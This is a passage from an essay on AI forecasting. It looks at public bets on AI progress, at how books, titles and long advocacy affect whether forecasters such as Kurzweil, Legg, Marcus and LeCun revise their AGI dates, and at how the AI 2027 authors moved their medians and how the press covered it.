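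| When | Image model | Score out of 5 | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Chen's team |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen's team |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander |

After Chen's verdict, Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait. The written terms helped somewhat, since he could not just keep saying he had won. But he had already written that the early result made him more certain that scale and ordinary progress could solve even very hard problems. He later said the judges were right to reject the early pictures, which had got some things right by coincidence.

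Strict grading annoyed other people too. Users of prediction markets had given a 62% chance that Chen would declare Alexander the winner by the end of 2023, and when Chen didn't, some of them insulted him. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, written by a reader when Imagen 3 came out, seemed to accept the fox, which Alexander marked wrong because it had no lipstick. A panel deciding whether a screenplay is "Oscar-caliber" will have a much harder job than judging five pictures against a checklist.

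In July 2025 the agreed judge, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, confirmed that Alexander had won, and Vitor conceded. Alexander reports in *Open Thread 390* that Vitor also complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms, claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologised for it and claimed victory again without consulting him. Alexander had written that he and Vitor agreed to let robots stand in for people, but he accepted the complaint and apologised.

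Vitor showed no sign in that exchange of changing his mind about AI in general, and he didn't have to. He could conclude that the task had never been AI-complete, which was more reasonable than concluding that general AI had arrived by June 2025. Marcus, who had long used similar prompts to criticise image models, called the victory post a "straw man" that didn't engage with the full case against current AI. In 2022, a commenter on Marcus (2022) had already said that the bar was very low. Onlookers thought Brundage's bar was too high and Alexander's too low, which gave the losing camp in each case a reason to discount the result.

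### Saying beforehand how far you would move

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, recorded their odds on one question without staking any money. In early 2022 Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold standard at the 2025 olympiad with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

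Both men had thought an AI was unlikely to win gold, but Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability. Someone who had given their outlooks equal weight should now give Yudkowsky's two-thirds. If no AI had won gold, the same person should have shifted only slightly the other way, to about 52% for Christiano, because he and Yudkowsky had given that outcome similar probabilities, 92% and 84%. Christiano described the prize as one bit of credit, meaning a doubling of the odds, and said that a larger set of bets would be better.

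Most bettors name only the event that would cost them money. Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. That is more useful than a stake for detecting lock-in, because readers can compare the revision he promised with his actual forecasts from 2026.

The wording of a bet mattered even for an exam with official marks. All the models missed problem 6, as *Hurtling through 2026* notes, so a bet on the hardest problem that year could have gone the other way. The IMO Grand Challenge, a separate contest to build a gold-winning AI, required developers to release the system publicly before the olympiad. Yudkowsky had noticed this requirement and said he was forecasting whether the ability would exist. Barnett and Besiroglu's milestone named the Grand Challenge, so a determined loser could have argued that Gemini's medal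 didn't count.

### Paying up and carrying on

The biologist Paul Ehrlich is the most famous example of a bettor who paid without changing his mind. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals, together worth $1,000, would cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, because a growing population would make them scarce. All five became cheaper. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 and went on warning about population growth.

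This may have been lock-in, but metal prices over one decade were a weak test of what Ehrlich believed. Researchers later applied the bet to ten-year periods across the twentieth century and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. He offered Simon a second bet, on environmental trends, but Simon declined because he thought the proposed measures did not reflect human welfare. Each man wanted to bet on the part of the argument he was most confident about, and losing would not have refuted the rest of his case.

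*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), shows the same gap in a bettor who revised his estimate in public. Remmelt lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about one in four, while his opponent gave him about 4%. As AI companies' revenues grew, he cut his estimate again, to one in eight, and said that the terms now favoured his opponent. He kept to the bet and still thought a crash "fairly likely". The criteria required, for example, that Anthropic's annual revenue fall below $400 million, and a serious crash could happen without that. So he lowered his estimate of his chance of winning more readily than his estimate of his chance of being broadly right.

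A public bet can be a poor test of a forecaster's view. Alexander explains in *Mantic Monday* that users of prediction markets coined the word "rulescuck" for someone who foresees an event correctly but loses on a technicality. People can also choose criteria that don't touch the disputed part of their view. The writer Freddie deBoer proposed a bet that the American economy would stay recognisable, with conditions such as a limit on income inequality. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen took deBoer's side on all but one item, while expecting AI to beat benchmarks faster than even optimists predict. A win for deBoer's side would therefore give little evidence about when AI will match human abilities.

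One much older AI bet is still unsettled. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil, through the Long Bets project, that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They staked $20,000 in total, for charity. The terms require judges to interview the computer and several humans at length by text, so a chatbot that fools people for five minutes doesn't settle the bet. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 throughout, but he published that date before making the bet, so the bet can't be his original reason for holding it.

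### Who bets, and who is watching

Barnett and Besiroglu revised their positions after betting in public, so a bet doesn't necessarily harden a forecaster's view. Losing doesn't necessarily soften it either, since Ehrlich held to his view after he lost. These cases don't show how common either response is.

People choose whether to bet, and those who would hate to admit a loss can refuse. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his AGI forecast in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, and he didn't accept. Doubt may not have been the reason, but without a bet he can't be included in any count of how losers behave. An offer that nobody accepts also puts less pressure on the person who makes it. In 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin said he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm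 that could prove theorems as well as he could. Taylor marks that forecast as false. During 2025 Taelin was already saying that AGI would probably come in 2026. The one-year delay could be too small a revision, or it could be what his original probabilities implied, but he hadn't published enough of them for anyone to tell.

The timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the bets. Barnett and Caplan both changed their positions in the weeks around GPT-4's release, when many people who had never bet on anything were shortening their timelines too. To find out what the bets contributed, we would need to compare them with sceptics who held similar views in 2022 but did not bet. The stakes were also small. Most of these people could easily afford to lose $100 or $1,000, so if they found losing hard, the money was probably not the reason.

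Barnett's audience probably mattered more than his stake. He conceded on a forum whose members admire people for admitting mistakes, and the replies congratulated him on following up and on his analysis of what had gone wrong. Conceding early may have helped his reputation. A sceptic whose readers would have treated the same concession as a betrayal had good reason to wait until the end of 2025.

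## What do books, brands and long advocacy add?

Books, well-known titles and decades of public argument probably make a forecast harder to change, but most of the evidence for this is indirect. The best-documented effect, a small one, is that a title can lead readers to credit its authors with a view they don't hold. The public record is mixed, since the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg have kept nearly the same AGI dates for more than twenty years, while Elon Musk has changed his. Prominent sceptics have mostly kept giving the same reasons, and some have avoided naming a date.

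### A date in print

An author can't edit a forecast date once the book is in the shops. Suppose Ruth finishes a book in late 2026 that predicts AGI by 2032, and her publisher releases it a year later. Interviewers will still quote 2032 to her in 2029. She can post a correction on her website, but few people who own the book will see it.

The closest experimental evidence is Deutsch and Gerard's comparison of paper sheets with erasable pads, which suggests that a lasting record matters whether or not anyone else reads it. Extending this result from judgments of line length to a book about AGI is a guess. A new book could also make revision easier by giving the author a natural occasion to say what has changed.

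Kurzweil has had two such occasions and kept his date both times. In 1999 he first forecast AGI by 2029, according to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gave the same year for human-level AI, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, and he defended it again when he published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024.

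He says he has kept the date because the trend behind it has held. In an interview with Science Friday about the 2024 book, he described a chart of how much computing a fixed amount of money buys. It rises 75-quadrillionfold over 81 years and ends at 135 billion calculations a second. He had assumed that matching a human would take about a trillion, and he read 2029 off the line. His arithmetic is consistent, since that growth rate means a doubling about every 17 months, which takes 135 billion to a trillion in just over four years. If the trend has continued as he expected, he has had no reason to change his forecast.

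But the chart only tracks the price of computing. The forecast also assumes that a trillion calculations a second are enough and that someone will know how to use them, and the chart can't show either.

In June 2024 Gary Marcus thought Ray Kurzweil had finally changed his AGI forecast, because in an interview Kurzweil seemed to put AGI later, perhaps in 2032. Kurzweil emailed him to say that he had neither revised nor redefined his prediction. He still defined AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can, and he still expected it by 2029. Writing as well as the best poets was a higher bar and might take longer. Marcus published the correction in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (2024) and added, "Kudos to him for staying strong to his position." On the same page, a reader congratulated Marcus for sharing changes as they happened.

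Kurzweil's distinction is reasonable, since most educated people can't write great poetry either. But he makes more than one claim about 2029, because he also expects a computer to pass the Turing test by then, which is the subject of his bet with Kapor. A machine could pass hours of text interviews and still fail at some of the work an educated person does.

He can also argue that others have moved towards his view. TWiT reports that experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 put AGI about 100 years away. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects it in 2028 or 2029, after saying five to ten years in December 2025. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old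 conjecture about prime numbers. A week earlier, according to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

On this reading, Kurzweil had no reason to revise his date because it was right. This is the best innocent explanation, and it may be correct. However, growing agreement on 2029 doesn't show that AGI will arrive then, and the way he words the forecast makes his updating hard to check. "By 2029" would also be right if AGI came in 2027, so faster progress gives him no reason to change it. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying that people might be convinced in 2027 or 2028. Without probabilities, nobody can tell whether his confidence fell in bad years for AI research and rose in good ones, as it should have.

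### Fifty per cent by 2028

Legg's forecasts are easier to check because he attaches probabilities to them.

| When | What Legg forecast |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011, answering a questionnaire | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| End of 2011 | A log-normal curve with its mode at 2025 and its mean at 2028 |
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 |
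| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 for "minimal AGI" |
| September 2026 | Still comfortable with 50% by 2028 for "minimal AGI" |
| Late 2026 | 65% by 2028 |

Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) recorded the earliest figures. Patel's interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, includes both the curve and the 2023 forecast. Legg repeated his forecast at the South by Southwest festival in March 2024. AI Business' *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) noted that it had once looked wildly optimistic, when the prevailing view was that AGI was 50 to 100 years away.

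Legg's central date barely moved between 2009 and 2011, but he became much less certain of it. In 2009 he put about 5% probability on dates after 2036, assuming his interval left equal probability on each side. Two years later he put 10% on dates after 2050. People who remembered only "2028" would have missed this change.

Keeping the date also concealed an update. A log-normal curve rises quickly and has a long tail of late dates. If we measure in years from the day of the forecast, it obeys

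median³ = mode × mean².

At the end of 2011, Legg's forecast for AGI had a mode 14 years away and a mean 17 years away, which puts his median about 16 years away, in late 2027. Someone who kept that probability distribution and learned nothing up to September 2026 except that AGI had not arrived would have a median of 2031, and would give AGI only about a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Legg still gave it 50%, so keeping his forecast unchanged required more than doubling those odds.

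His own explanation makes that plausible. He told Patel that he formed the belief around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially, which would give people a reason to find algorithms that could use them. He thought that during the 2020s it would then become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. By 2023 that was happening. Because he drew on Kurzweil, their two dates shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

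Some of what Legg expected came late. In 2009 he thought computers capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second would be commonplace by 2020, but the first publicly ranked one appeared in 2022. In 2011 he expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. The closest match that readers of that forecast later suggested was DeepMind's Gato, from 2022. Either delay, taken alone, was a reason to move his AGI date later. Legg may well have thought the success of language models outweighed both delays, but outsiders can't see how he weighed them.

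Shane Legg's label "minimal AGI" is newer than the standard it describes, though it could look like a redefinition to save the date. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, the term means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform. In 2023, Legg had already defined AGI for Patel as a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically do, "possibly more". The label still matters because some people who hear "AGI by 2028" will picture a machine that does what Einstein did. Legg expects full AGI, which would include feats such as developing new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI, in the early 2030s.

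In September 2026, after executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had claimed that AGI was here, he called such declarations premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Someone who mainly wanted to see his forecast confirmed could have agreed with the executives.

Inc. Russia reported the rise to 65% after a run of scientific results in November, but didn't say whether the figure referred to minimal AGI. The rise nearly doubles the odds, so he did respond to news despite having long held his earlier number. But this revision made his old date look better, so announcing it can't have hurt his reputation much. A fall to 35% would be stronger evidence that he can revise freely.

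### Advocacy without a fixed date

Musk has talked about AI in public for years, yet he has changed his dates. In 2022 he said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet against that forecast. In the interview that TeamDay quotes, Kurzweil gives Musk's date as 2026. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that on 22 November 2026 Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity.

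In the post, he named no model and gave no specific evidence, although a day earlier he had called the Riemann proof a feat of superintelligence. He also used a grander word than AGI without defining it, so it is hard to tell whether his forecast came true or he changed what he was forecasting. The charitable reading is that progress came faster than he expected and he said so, as Hassabis did.

Repeating a date in public is evidently not enough to keep a forecaster from changing it. Musk might have kept to 2029 if he had published a book predicting it, or he may lose little by changing his AGI date because he is famous for cars and rockets. Legg complicates the first explanation, since he kept his 2028 date for years through blog posts and interviews, without a bestseller that included it. With so few people to compare, the effect of books remains conjecture.

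### What readers hear in a title

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have described how a title can mislead. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they also consider "normal". They use the title phrase to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and advise on how to treat it.

Many readers took the word "normal" in "AI as Normal Technology" differently from how Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor meant it. In September 2025 the two wrote in their newsletter, which has the same title, that the word may have led some people to think they expected nothing surprising. Others mistook them for AI sceptics. They added that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it wouldn't have signalled their opposition to talk of superintelligence.

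Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange. They expect AI to affect society slowly even if its abilities keep advancing quickly, because companies, laws and habits take time to change. Neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should therefore change whether people accept their view.

This is direct evidence that a title can distort what readers think the authors believe. But it comes from the authors, who may underestimate how much the essay itself caused the confusion. It doesn't show that the title made them slower to change their minds, though it plausibly could have. Readers who hear "AI progress is slow" will treat every impressive model as a refutation. The authors will then spend years answering objections to a claim they never made, and may get into the habit of treating good news about AI as other people's misunderstanding.

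People also repeat forecast dates without their probabilities. Legg told Patel that he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and predicted that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong. "Come on, I said 50% chance," he said. The podcast episode's title includes "2028 AGI" but omits the probability.

### From snake oil to normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter, which had shared the title of their 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*. Their position mostly didn't change with the name, because the old one had never stood for a view about AGI dates. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor traced the old name to his doctoral research on how badly AI predicts social outcomes such as civil wars. In *At a glance*, he and Narayanan describe a change of subject, from calling out dubious and harmful applications already in use to looking further ahead.

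They may also have changed which reason they lean on. One of their June 2024 essays is subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when." Scaling means improving AI by giving it more data and computing power. By September 2025 they were insisting that their expectation of slow change did not depend on capabilities stalling. The two positions are compatible, since progress can continue by other means after scaling runs out. But the later argument is safer, because almost no technical result could disprove it. They didn't invent it for the occasion, though, as they had already written in August 2024 about how hard it is to turn a model into a useful product.

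Their recent essays take the same position. One from June 2026 argues that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't, and another from August reports that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

They give no year for AGI, so they have no date to revise, and they doubt that people would necessarily recognise AGI even once it was built. When the AI 2027 team asks them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025. When pressed for the year in which AI transforms the world, they decline because, they say, the question only makes sense within the other side's view of how technology works.

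They do offer an explanation for why such views change so rarely, and it doesn't involve reputation. In their view, the assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence in a worldview support one another, so someone who replaces one part risks ending up with an inconsistent mixture. They accept that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. People who think like this would behave like the forecaster with a fixed cost of revising in the section on professional forecasters. They would keep their views unchanged for a long time and then revise them by a large amount, even if nobody were watching.

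This makes it important to know what would change their minds. They are developing tests meant to warn when AI agents cross thresholds that could transform whole fields, and they say that reaching those thresholds would make their claims about slow adoption much harder to defend. They have also made falsifiable predictions, including that AI won't meaningfully beat trained humans at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events.

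### Readers who came for a stance

A newsletter tends to attract subscribers who already agree with its writer. Suppose 10,000 people hear about Ruth's, and half of them expect AGI soon. If 10% of that half subscribe, along with 1% of the rest, she has 550 readers, and 500 of them (91%) share her view. Even if she only wants to learn from her readers' replies, those replies will make her date look better supported than it is. If they also pay her, she risks losing income by disagreeing with them.

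The sorting follows almost from arithmetic alone, but the claim that paying readers pressure forecasters to keep their dates is conjecture. Experiments on how audiences judge a change of mind mostly asked people to rate strangers, and none of the participants were paying subscribers.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to describing an audience's influence. They called the reception of their essay "a strong signal" to spend more time on AI's medium-term future, and they are turning it into a book, due in 2027. Readers therefore influenced their choice of topic, but nothing they report suggests that readers influenced their beliefs. Their newsletter claimed over 60,000 readers, and the directory Sidestack has since listed more than 78,000 free subscribers, so renaming the newsletter doesn't appear to have driven many people away. But we can't tell from this how readers would have reacted if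 Narayanan and Kapoor had announced that superintelligence was near.

Kurzweil has an audience that practically takes his 2029 date for AGI as given. Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)* promoted a five-hour conversation with him and 100 participants at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2026. One of the questions was what the world will look like "when AGI arrives in 2029". The 86% is his own score for 147 earlier predictions. One more miss would barely change that score, but few of the participants would have regarded 2029 as just another prediction.

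If Kurzweil moved his AGI forecast from 2029 to 2040, organisers would need a new agenda and he might lose his current audience, which could discourage him from revising it. But he chose 2029 long before he had this audience, so it can't explain the choice, and nothing he has said suggests that it is why he keeps the date.

### The same argument for a quarter of a century

Years of arguing for a position can make it feel like part of who you are. Laboratory studies offer limited support for this. Falk and Zimmermann found that people like to stay consistent with an answer they have already given, and students in Vaidis and colleagues' replication became about half a point more favourable to a policy after writing one short essay supporting it. Nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing with more essays or levels off after a few.

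Marcus would be a natural case to study. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) describes an October 2025 talk in which he said he had pointed out in 1998 that systems of this kind often fail outside the range of their training data. In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, he and Ernest Davis argued for building common sense and deeper understanding into machines. In his 2022 essay on deep learning hitting a wall, he argued that scaling was not a law of the universe and wouldn't solve the core problems.

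In the talk Marcus said that this essay "basically got me excommunicated from the AI field". If so, he probably didn't take the position to gain professional standing. He was rewarded later, when Richard Sutton, a respected researcher whose best-known essay favours raw computing power over human cleverness, publicly praised him for arguing "again and again" that language models have limits. Such praise could make the position harder to give up now, but that is a guess based on how anyone in his place might react, and the talk offers no evidence that it has affected him.

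Marcus makes two claims that critics often treat as one. In June 2024 he stood by his prediction that AGI would not arrive by 2029. His other claim is about the method for reaching it. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he told an audience in December 2025 that language models are "like a dress rehearsal" for AGI, and that real AGI could deliver what they have failed to. If a quite different kind of system reaches AGI in 2031, he is right about both the date and the method, but if a language model combined with other components gets there in 2028, he is wrong about the date and can still say he was right about the method.

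Marcus's reactions to the mathematical results of late 2026 show how he handles awkward evidence. On 7 October, after OpenAI published a large batch of new results, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system behind them could be either a legitimate step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, with no generality at all. He complained that nobody could tell which, because OpenAI had revealed neither its procedure nor its failure rate.

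The Riemann proof was a harder case. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He argued that if AGI had arrived, the project wouldn't have needed an exceptional mathematician to guide it for months. He added that the written version runs to 250,000 pages and that nobody has so far learned a general lesson from it about how to do mathematics.

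Alpöge's account supports part of this. He says he guided the work to the right starting point, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. Other mathematicians disagreed about the result's value. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* quotes one who objected that the proof doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true, and another who thought it could become one of the pinnacles of the subject once people understand it.

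Marcus hasn't changed his date or his conclusion about AGI, but he now puts a different reason first. In 1998 he stressed that these systems fail on things unlike their training. A proof that had eluded mathematicians since 1859 is at least some evidence against a strong version of that claim. In November 2026 he stressed the human's role, which might shrink with the next model. The best reply on his behalf is the one he had sketched in October, that success in mathematics may not spread to other areas. A computer can check every step of a proof, which gives AI a kind of practice it can't get in most of life. That reply is coherent, and anyone can test it by giving the same system problems whose answers no program can check. His bet with Brundage commits him to some tests like that.

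The computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has changed even less. In 2022 he was asking how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when machines can't. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that he asked much the same thing in reply to Musk on 22 November 2026. He pointed out that no car can yet drive itself anywhere and in all conditions (level-5 autonomy), despite billions of hours of training data, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do untaught.

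Some of LeCun's readers replied that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. The first reply shows that the gap has narrowed, though not that it has closed. The second bears directly on LeCun's argument that humans pick up something from ordinary life that current AI lacks. An argument can stay the same for years because the shortfall it describes is still there. LeCun's reply to Musk gave no date for human-level AI, so it can't show whether his timeline has moved. He also didn't address the proof. Musk was judging AI by a mathematical achievement and LeCun by skills in the physical world, so both could describe the same machines accurately and still disagree about whether to call them superintelligent.

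People with short timelines accept much of the sceptics' argument about what current systems lack. In 2023 Legg told Patel that language models lacked episodic memory, the ability to learn a specific fact quickly and retain it, and that fixing this would probably require a change of architecture. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis still lists memory, continual learning and reliable reasoning among the problems that researchers must solve before AGI, but he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. He and Legg differ from Marcus and LeCun largely over how long solving these problems will take. A sceptic could therefore shorten his timeline a great deal without taking back what he has argued since the 1990s. He would only have to say that someone was about to supply the missing piece, which would be much less embarrassing than saying that nothing had ever been missing.

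## What happened when the authors of AI 2027 moved their dates?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote the AI 2027 scenario with three others, moved their AGI forecasts later several times after publishing it, then earlier again in 2026. The year in the title didn't stop them from revising, but it affected how the revisions were received, because critics and journalists measured them from 2027, which was neither man's median when the scenario came out.

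### Why 2027?

In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next few years of AI that readers later found surprisingly accurate. He promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but a year later he joined OpenAI, where he could speculate less freely in public. He left in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. His co-authors included Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, and Scott Alexander, the blogger who won the picture bet with Vitor.

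*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might automate coding and then AI research during 2027, leading to an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. The scenario has one ending in which companies race ahead and AI kills everyone by mid-2030, and another that is more hopeful. The authors called it their "best guess" about what superhuman AI might look like, said they aimed for predictive accuracy, and offered prizes for rival scenarios.

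Lifland explained the choice of year in an August 2026 AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. When the team started writing, the scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median. His median had moved later by the time they published, but nearly everyone on the team still considered 2027 the most likely year or close to it.

Alexander had disclosed at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028. He wrote that the team kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and partly because changing it would have been annoying. The second reason reflects the fixed amount of work a revision takes, like the time an economist needs to rerun a large model. The team had written the story one period at a time, each following from the last, then thrown it away and done it again. Moving everything by a year would have meant a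 lot of rewriting, even for a team with no reputation to protect.

Lifland's own forecast was further from 2027. Two versions of the team's forecasting model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. Lifland thought the model might be wrong or incomplete, so he put that milestone at 2030 and AGI at 2031. He had put his name to a scenario that ran about four years ahead of his own median for AGI.

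### The medians

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published the history of both men's median AGI forecasts. A dash means it gave no figure for that period.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Early to mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
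| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland compiled the list from old posts, surveys and comments, and the entries aren't all forecasts of the same thing. Kokotajlo's first two are guesses at what his median would have been, based on the 30% and later 40% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. His November 2020 figure was for the "point of no return", and one from November 2023 was for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. The latest are for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The change of milestone could therefore explain a difference of a year or two between rows far apart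 in the list, but probably not the twenty-year drop during 2020.

Both men were unusually candid about why they revised their forecasts. Kokotajlo said he moved to 2028 mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He added that the argument probably convinced him because events such as a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had already shaped his intuitions. Lifland said in the AI Futures Project's history that he had forgotten why he moved from 2038 to 2035, but thought it was partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. He doesn't claim to know whether he learned from them or drifted towards the views of his new colleagues.

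### A critic of the model

In mid-2025 a pseudonymous writer called titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind AI 2027. Among other things, it criticized a version of the model in which the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At that rate, all the doublings together take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four months, AI can complete infinitely long tasks after forty months, whether it starts from tasks of one minute or one hour. A forecast built this way depends heavily on the assumed 10% reduction and much less on how capable AI is today.

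Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear explanations, promised to fix most of them, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. But he still thought that publishing the model in that state had been reasonable and that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

Lifland was defending a modest claim, "a serious possibility", though he could look as if he was doing so at the expense of the details. He had never relied fully on the model, since his own median for a superhuman coder was already two or three years later than the model's. In July 2025 he also moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and "downlift", evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down. He didn't say how much of the change was due to titotal's criticism.

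### The dispute over the title

In November 2025 Kokotajlo posted on X that AI progress seemed "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He said the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. He said he was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took this as an admission that the scenario had failed. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry and felt he had been "sold a bill of goods". Vice President JD Vance had alluded to the scenario in an interview that May, and Marcus argued that the government had built its AI policy around a fantasy.

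Marcus wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That was roughly fair, since Kokotajlo's median was around 2030. But Marcus also wrote that AGI was "NOT in fact coming" in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo did not believe that, and the forecast of his that Ord reproduced still gave AGI a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. When a forecaster moves a little towards the other camp, that camp may claim him as a convert, which gives him a reason to be wary of moving at all.

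Marcus had objected from the start that the future was far more likely to turn out differently from the scenario. Its authors agree. Lifland told AXRP that a vague story is more likely to come true than a detailed one, but a detailed one can still be worth writing because it gives people a specific hypothesis to examine. Marcus and the authors disagree about whether it is fair to put a year in the title when you think the events probably won't happen by then.

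The critics reasonably argue that a title is a claim. Far more people hear "AI 2027" than read the footnotes, and the authors chose the name knowing this. They also said they were aiming for accuracy, so a busy official could easily have taken 2027 as the year they expected. Even a sympathetic forum commenter wished the authors had warned more visibly about the backlash that would follow an uneventful 2027, because such warnings appeared only in places like the first footnote.

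The authors reply that they never claimed to be confident about 2027 and that AI 2027 emphasised their uncertainty several times. On 22 November they added a note to its front page explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. They have conceded that they hadn't reported those medians very prominently. Some of their defenders argue instead that even a 10% chance of such an upheaval by 2027 is far higher than most people assume and would justify planning for it. That may be true, but the title gives the year without a probability.

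Alexander published Kokotajlo's 2028 figure at the launch, so the evidence doesn't support the charge that the authors invented the longer medians afterwards. The charge that the title misled people is stronger. The title has the same problem as Ruth telling a journalist "2028" when her median is 2032, but a project's name stays in public view for longer than the week an article does.

### The January headlines

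On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model. The Guardian covered it under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc. ran "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal exactly how long humanity had left.

On 27 January, the project responded by listing three kinds of error in the articles. Some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with newer medians. Several also attributed to Kokotajlo the default dates on the model's website, which came from the settings of Lifland, whose timelines were considerably longer. The project accepted that some of the confusion was understandable and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

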